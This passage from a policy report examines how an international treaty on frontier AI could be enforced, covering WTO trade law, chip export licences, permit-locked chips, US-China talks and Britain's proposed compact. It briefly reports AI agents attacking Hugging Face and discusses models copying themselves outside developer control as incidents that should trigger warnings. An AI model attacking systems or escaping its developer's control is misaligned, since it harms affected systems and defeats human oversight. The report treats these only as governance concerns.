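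The national security exception is the most promising. It lets a member do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, for example in an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country alone decides when this applies, but WTO panels disagreed in 2019 and 2022 and examined for themselves whether an emergency existed. In practice, the rules may not stop a determined government, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked appointments. But a penalty of doubtful legality would give the accused state a reason to retaliate and to present itself as the victim.

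Nordhaus would amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Changing WTO rules for AI would require very broad support among the organization's more than 160 members, many of which would fear becoming targets. The parties to an AI treaty could instead agree to accept specified trade penalties from one another. The Vienna Convention allows some members of a treaty to modify it among themselves if this does not affect the rights of the rest. In 2015, however, the WTO's appeal judges doubted that members could change WTO rules this way. Even if such an agreement were valid, it would bind only the parties to the AI treaty, so it could support penalties against members that cheated but not the tariffs on outsiders on which Nordhaus's club depends.

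## Can access to AI chips serve as reward and penalty?

Refusing to sell a country AI chips would directly affect its AI laboratories, whereas tariffs affect its exporters. Few countries could make their own chips. Several proposed AI agreements would therefore let states buy chips as long as they follow the rules, and cut off states that break them. The United States already restricts chip sales, but mainly to stay ahead of China, and no agreement on AI safety governs those restrictions.

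### Who controls the supply

Making an AI chip takes several specialised industries, and a few firms dominate each. Designers lay out billions of transistors with dedicated software. A factory prints the design onto silicon, using machines that draw the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The processor is then packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it running.

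| Step | Main firms | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (United States) | Google's own chips had about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's had most of the rest |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Three firms have most of the market |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and nearly all leading AI chips outside China |
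| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three firms make nearly all of it |

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

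US export rules cover even foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. But the United States does not control every step of chip production, and it still needs allies to restrict their own machines and materials. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that one Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

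China can apply similar pressure through its rare earth exports. These were still about 50% below their earlier level in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. A chip penalty against China could therefore lead to shortages of magnets and motors elsewhere.

### Licences for chips and rented computing

Export licences are the simplest way to tie chip access to an agreement. Supplier states would approve sales only to countries that complied, as in the plan to let only certified states import advanced chips. They could also deliver large orders in batches, so that a country caught cheating would lose the next batch.

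The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shows how detailed such licences can be. Officials consider sales to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has less than half the computing speed of its successor, the B200. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment.

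These conditions protect American supply and keep chips from prohibited users. They don't require buyers to limit training runs or test models for dangerous abilities, but a treaty could add those requirements to the same paperwork.

So far the offer has drawn few orders. In May the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but The Next Web reported that none had shipped by the end of that month's summit in Beijing. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described a "paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips. This is a problem for any agreement that offers chips as a reward, because China may not want a reward that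 the United States can withdraw.

A developer that cannot buy chips may still rent them in another country. To close this gap, the United States introduced a rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' overseas subsidiaries. If a data centre later starts serving any of these customers, its operator may need a licence even if it bought the chips for another purpose.

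The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for training, 760 chips would do about 2.6 x 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than 3% of a 10^26 FLOP run. The threshold therefore covers far smaller projects than most proposed caps on frontier training. It applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing its chips between buildings.

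The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so even this penalty works mainly by threatening future purchases.

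### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary export licence gives the supplier little control over a chip after delivery. Periodic authorisation would extend that control by making the chip stop or slow down unless its owner regularly obtained a new permit.

The manufacturer would build a counter and a public key into the chip. A keyholder would issue each permit as a short message signed with the matching secret key. The chip would check the signature and then work for a further period, such as 30 days, or for a set number of calculations. The owner could load the permit from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

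In a shared-key version, the chip would accept a permit only if several governments had signed it. Any one of them could halt the chip by refusing to sign. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence mentions this option, which would let China stop American chips and the United States stop Chinese ones.

Giving every government a veto makes the system fragile. Suppose five governments must sign every month, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to a breach. The chance that all of them sign for a full year is 0.99^60, or about 55%, which leaves about a 45% chance of a needless shutdown. If any three signatures were enough, the yearly chance of a needless shutdown would fall to about 0.01%. But three governments could then approve the work over the objections of two that had good evidence of cheating.

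Longer permits would give diplomats more time to settle a dispute, but also more time to a state that was cheating. A state with 60-day permits and about 48,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run before its permits expired. Applying the locks only to large training clusters would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown, since chatbots and hospital software would keep working. The parties would then have to ensure that nobody moved unlocked chips into a training cluster.

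| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What is only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales licences | American licences, with separate conditions for China | Licences that depend on compliance with an AI agreement |
| Limits on remote access | The American rule of November 2026 | A joint cut-off by all major suppliers after a breach |
| Chip tracking | Ordinary export records and investigations | A US Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips |
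| Periodic authorisation | No leading AI chip is known to require a government's regular permission | Locks built into new chips |
| Shared keys | No working scheme between governments | Permits that several governments must sign |

China would almost certainly reject locks that only the United States controlled. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia said its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. Keys held by both countries would be fairer, but a government might still try to remove the locks from chips it held. Chinese manufacturers would also have to put equivalent locks in their own chips, or China could use unlocked domestic chips instead.

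### Pax Silica and its critics

The United States has also organised other countries to protect chip supplies. It launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as participants, and notes that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* describes a reliable supply chain as "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

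Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They agreed to identify and protect sensitive technologies, from materials to manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports and power networks. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on security, and calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies.

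The State Department's description of Pax Silica, as Times of Oman reported it, includes no limit on frontier training and no automatic penalty for breaking one. Pax Silica could later help enforce such a limit, since its members could coordinate what they sell. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, are not among the ten signatories, so the signatories alone could not control the supply of advanced chips.

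The Chinese foreign ministry responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive blocs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*. The article argues that separate supply chains would raise costs and slow innovation, and that American controls have encouraged China's own chipmakers. The last argument is the most relevant to an AI agreement, because each threat to withhold chips gives the threatened country another reason to stop relying on foreign chips.

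Other governments also have reasons for caution. In August the State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI and planned to make countries choose between its coalition and China's, according to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). In the Philippines, a planned Pax Silica industrial hub raised concerns that the country would lose jurisdiction over part of its territory. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, had to respond to these concerns (Seth, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, 2026).

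Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the United States filed the rule that added licence requirements for it. Chip diversion may be a good reason for those requirements, but a country considering an AI agreement would want to know whether complying with the agreement was enough to obtain chips.

### How long would the leverage last?

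China still depends heavily on foreign computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia is expanding much faster.

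These figures understate what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, and estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's supply. The November rule may reduce the amount rented, but nobody can yet measure its effect.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One takes the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by estimated sales per seller. The combined 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly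 because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Even the low figure would be enough for ten simultaneous training runs like the 29,000-chip, 100-day run described earlier, if the chips were in suitable clusters. Epoch AI also notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. If China joined an agreement and enforced it at home, smuggling chips through China to other countries would become harder. But China would have little reason to help enforce a penalty against itself.

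Chip supply will probably remain a strong source of leverage over China until at least 2028. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production could shorten that period, while continued growth at Nvidia could extend it. But even with far fewer chips, China could still have enough for a prohibited training run. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling tenfold a year, suppliers will lose the power to deny China that capability much sooner than they lose their lead in chip production.

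The leverage should last longer over countries with no advanced chip industry. The Gulf states, for example, could not quickly replace imported chips, although they might eventually buy Chinese ones. Suppliers could also guarantee chips to such countries as a reward for accepting limits.

### Why a cut-off leaves installed chips running

An ordinary AI chip does not need its manufacturer's permission to keep running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate data centre operators that new advice on licences did not require them to stop using their existing chips.

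Refusing spare parts and software updates would cause some trouble but probably wouldn't stop a determined government. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. Even if each interruption had permanently destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost only about 17% of its chips in a year at that rate. A government could also take working parts from less important machines.

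Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips mainly limits the growth of its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a country that began with 10% of it and received no more chips would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, even though almost all of its existing chips would still work.

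China would not fall behind that quickly because it makes some of its own chips. It could also do a lot of damage with the chips it already has. The 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate are nearly 100 times the number the 100-day run would need. Some are in other countries, and others are too scattered to train one model, but a government could redirect a small share to a secret project.

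Cutting off a state's supply of new chips works better against a slow build-up than a sudden breach. If a forbidden training run takes 100 days, the state would feel most of the harm after the run has finished. A state that planned to cheat could also stockpile chips first. Suppliers could limit stockpiles, but the same chips run ordinary AI services, so a tight limit would also hurt states that meant to comply.

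Locks on new chips would take time to help. If every new chip had a lock from now on and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would make up only 16% of the total after two years. But that 16% would include nearly all of today's chips, and the stock at the end of 2025 alone, about 20 million H100 equivalents, could support almost 700 of the 100-day runs at once.

### Who should write the rules?

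Control by a supplier state could infringe on a country's sovereignty more than international inspectors would. Inspectors can enter agreed sites and report what they find, while a supplier can stop a country's data centres from growing for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If the supplier also held the only keys to the chips, it could shut those data centres down.

American policy has changed often enough to justify this worry. The United States introduced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. It restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and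 wrote the latest rule.

Diplomacy can also delay a penalty. ABC News reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A chip penalty would be a poor deterrent if the supplying country might suspend it to secure a trade deal.

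The American case for Pax Silica, as presented in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, includes the complaint that America's opponents are using dependency "as a leash." Countries that rely on American chips could make the same complaint about the United States.

The best answer to this objection is for buyers and suppliers to set the rules together. Their agreement would specify which breaches justify refusing to sell chips, what evidence is needed, how long the penalty lasts and how a country can regain access. It would also require suppliers to sell agreed quantities to countries that comply. An accused state could respond to the evidence before losing a major shipment, except when the delay would let it finish a dangerous training run.

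This would make the penalty more acceptable to China, which objects to unilateral restrictions. The United States would also give up some sovereignty, because its officials could no longer refuse a covered sale over an unrelated dispute. Congress might resist. According to ABC News, senators have proposed that Congress review licences for advanced chips sold to China. A treaty would have to limit that review for the promise to supply chips to be credible.

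A written rule would not make the penalty equal in practice, because China could not cut the United States off from American-designed chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold manufacturing, memory or chipmaking machines, but they depend on American protection or trade. China could reserve the right to restrict rare earths after an American breach, although this would harm many other industries. Shared keys would give China a penalty closer to the American one, if both countries accepted them and neither could remove the locks.

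Restricting chip supply is therefore better suited to stopping other countries from overtaking the United States and China than to restraining those two. They could agree to refuse large shipments to any country outside the agreement that was building a data centre for training above the cap. Both would benefit from the restriction, and neither would have to give the other control over chips it already owned. The rule would need to apply to Huawei's exports as well as Nvidia's, and countries willing to accept the cap would need a guaranteed way to keep buying chips.

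## What have the United States, China and Britain agreed or proposed so far?

Joint rules on chip exports would need closer cooperation than the United States and China have managed so far. By 6 December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to the American government, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country had promised to limit what its AI developers build. Britain wants a broader agreement in 2027, but its proposal so far consists of four principles.

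### What the United States rejects

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although the United States endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration.

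The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created inspections. Trump said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role but did not explain how the system would work.

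The two speeches are compatible, because Trump wanted to use AI to check for biological weapons, while Kratsios refused to put AI itself under international control. Trump's proposal still shows that his administration does not object in principle to international verification. Kratsios's wording also does not rule out a treaty that governments run among themselves.

American leaders also object to limits on AI because the United States might lose its lead. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty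 that left all decisions to national governments would not remove this objection.

The United States also planned to press other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). That position rules out a supranational regulator and probably an international inspectorate, but it would still allow countries to implement agreements themselves and the two leading powers to check each other.

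### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words.

The statement is a political promise, not a treaty. It required no change from the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It was a larger step for China, which had apparently not made the commitment publicly before. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise. The promise also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still interpret warning data and recommend a response to a leader who has minutes to decide.

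Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would prefer agreed red lines and more detailed methods for assessing risk, and would extend the commitment to Russia, Britain and France. His views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

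### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but it did not say what the talks would cover. Bessent said the goal was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

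The talks took about four months to start. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At the Washington summit the two presidents agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, though the American version says the next exchange will be "by" November and the Chinese version says "in" November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The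 Chinese list of outcomes, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI".

These differences matter little for a dialogue, but a limit on training would need a single signed text. If two governments each announced the limit in their own words, they could later disagree in good faith about whether someone had broken it.

### A channel without a threshold

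Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

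Neither government has explained publicly which incidents would require a warning or what the warning should contain. It is also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published terms do not specify, for example, whether the United States would have to warn China about an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July.

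The Cold War agreements that this channel resembles were more precise. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the route of the cable. In 1971 the two governments agreed to use it to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A similar agreement on AI could require a warning when a model copies itself outside its developer's control, or when AI agents attack systems in the other country.

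A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI failure that looked like a military attack could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

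### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, which AsiaOne published, he described a narrower promise that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

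The two versions would have different effects. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. A rule covering any military decision might forbid that, while a rule covering only major operations would not. The narrower version would probably change little, since neither country is known to let software start a war. It also does not define involvement. An officer who spends seconds approving each of hundreds of targets suggested by AI is involved but may exercise little judgement.

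China's account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own position, not as something the presidents agreed. Bessent may still be right, because such accounts are selective and the Chinese government may have agreed to more than it published. But it would be hard to hold China to a promise it has not publicly confirmed. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

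### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI capable of improving itself without human direction might be close, and called for urgent agreement on what he named the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

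- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

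A treaty could turn the second and third guardrails into obligations by setting a deadline for reporting incidents and specifying what experts may examine. The first is harder to make into a rule; the UN's scientific panel has warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. If governments took this guardrail literally, they might have to stop developers from building some systems, but the British text does not mention a pause or a compute threshold. The fourth is too vague for anyone to judge whether a country is complying.

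Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those standards will be a better guide to the compact's ambition than the guardrails are. In 2019 the G20, including the United States and China, adopted voluntary AI principles that included transparency, safety and accountability. A second set of principles would add little unless it defined what developers must test and who sees the results.

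Little is public about how other governments have reacted. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or limit it to what Washington already accepts. Britain might reduce American resistance by relying on existing national institutes instead of creating a new oversight body. Burnham has offered his institute's expertise to other countries.

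Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is very close to what Xi said in Shenzhen. China would probably find it harder to accept standards written by a British institute and its mostly Western partners. Britain also weakened its claim to be an honest broker in November by joining the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, which China's foreign ministry criticised as bloc-building.

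Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill. It therefore has little AI law of its own to offer as a model. Waiting avoids imposing rules on British developers that their foreign rivals escape, but if the negotiations take years, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law. For now, Burnham can only ask AI companies to be transparent.

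### Applying the four tests

| Agreement or proposal | Who joins | Change required | Would others notice a breach? | Response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | Little | Very unlikely | None specified |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | United States and China | Officials must meet and exchange views | Yes, if meetings stopped | None specified |
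| Incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | Potentially a lot, because each must tell a rival about serious failures | Only if the other side heard about the incident elsewhere | None specified |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States; China has not publicly confirmed the military promise | Little or a lot, depending on the wording | Very unlikely | None specified |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain hopes for the whole G20 | Depends on the standards | Partly, if independent experts get access | None proposed |

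Using the incident channel could be harder for governments than it appears, because reporting a serious failure would reveal something about a country's most advanced models and might embarrass an important company. Keeping quiet would be easy and often safe. Unless both governments come to fear an uncontrolled system more than each other, the channel will probably work best for incidents that the other country is about to discover anyway.

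### First steps or cheap promises?

Supporters of these talks can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They signed the agreement on accidents in September 1971 and the first limits on their long-range weapons eight months later. The hotline and the accidents agreement gave officials practice in negotiating with each other, though they did not necessarily cause the treaties that followed, because the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough from the Washington summit, but cites analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

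Some Chinese experts also favour starting small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and a common vocabulary. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on incidents and on methods for evaluating models. She warns that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. These views are not official positions, but they fit well with the designs that respect sovereignty, particularly narrow rules and reciprocal verification.

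The less generous interpretation is that both governments want credit for managing AI's dangers without accepting any limits. Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, although it has no published text and no means of verification. A government that can point to a dialogue may find it easier to resist calls for a cap on training. On this view, the talks are worse than useless because they make it look as if someone is dealing with the problem.

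There is little evidence that the talks have replaced stricter limits, since neither government was offering any and the two had not formally discussed the risks for two years. But the Cold War comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the early nuclear agreements included specific duties and the American and Chinese promises so far do not. Those promises have required so little of either government that they are almost no evidence of whether it would accept a cap. Better evidence would be a published list of incidents that require a warning, or a warning about a failure that the other side could not have discovered for itself. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami, where they could agree on such a list without creating a new institution or limiting training runs.

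## Would such an agreement restrain states when it matters?

Many treaties require as little of states as the American and Chinese promises on AI do, so a good record of compliance with treaties in general is weak evidence that states would respect a strict cap on training frontier AI models.

### Compliance and depth

States usually keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists concluded from this that punishment hardly matters. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or events outside a government's control. They recommended advice, assistance and openness instead of penalties.

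Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. To judge a treaty, one has to know its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, froze launchers roughly at existing levels. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of whether either country would have obeyed a strict one.

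In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of a punishment lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of endless punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

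A punishment deters a breach only if the cheating state loses at least as much as it gained. The law on countermeasures, however, requires a response to be proportionate to the victim's injury. This is a problem for AI agreements because a state that secretly trained a forbidden model might gain far more than its rival could show it had lost.

Downs and colleagues found some support for their argument in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in 1994, they created the World Trade Organization (WTO) and took that veto away.

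Oil tanker rules are a more encouraging example for designs without a central authority. For decades, ships ignored international limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. From 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and ports themselves could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost operators about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. It also helped that a missing tank is much easier to notice than an illegal discharge at night. This favours AI rules about equipment, such as limits on how chips are connected, over rules about what the chips compute. But punishing a great power is much harder than punishing a shipping company.

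### Can shallow treaties deepen?

The usual reply is that a shallow treaty can be a first step, as the early version of the Montreal Protocol was. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation often begins this way, and they think that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. They deny only that states can keep deepening their cooperation without stronger penalties.

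The main difficulty with starting from a shallow AI agreement is the time it could take to deepen. Trade rules took 47 years to get from GATT to the WTO. The Montreal Protocol deepened much faster, but it was helped by ready substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, and frontier AI has no ready substitute.

Depth also tends to conflict with participation. A group that admits only states unlikely to cheat can set stricter rules and enforce them, while a treaty that everyone can accept will probably require little. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may explain why large groups of states often cooperate only shallowly, though they say they do not know whether the trade-off is real. The trade-off should be milder than usual for a cap on frontier training, because the United States and China have most of the computing power and could make a deep treaty between themselves.

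### What 224 studies found

The broadest test of whether treaties work is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, and pooled the 82 better studies.

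*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. It reports no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. One possible explanation is that repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

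For the five fields other than trade and finance, the team also compared four features of treaty design. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

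That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, which include most of the American–Soviet agreements that a US–Chinese cap would resemble. And governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to comply with, so the penalties may not have caused their compliance.

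Still, the result for transparency gives reason to doubt that verification will be enough. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after a violation was detected, and much of the writing on AI verification does not address that question. The success of trade treaties is somewhat encouraging, because they give members benefits that other members can withdraw. Access to chips could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement, at least for countries that have to import them.

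### Kyoto and the Biological Weapons Convention

Some of the Kyoto Protocol's greenhouse gas targets for 2008 to 2012 required very little of states. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, although they had already fallen by roughly a third when the Soviet economy collapsed.

Researchers disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions at all. They have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. One method compares a country that had a target with a combination of countries that had none, chosen so that their combined emissions had previously followed a similar path. *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, by Almer and Winkler, applied this method to the major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence of any reduction. Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol* (2019) used a related method on industrialised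 countries as a group and called the protocol a hidden success. Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* puts Maamoun's estimate at about 7% below the level expected without the protocol. Both studies could be roughly right, since a modest average effect may not show up country by country.

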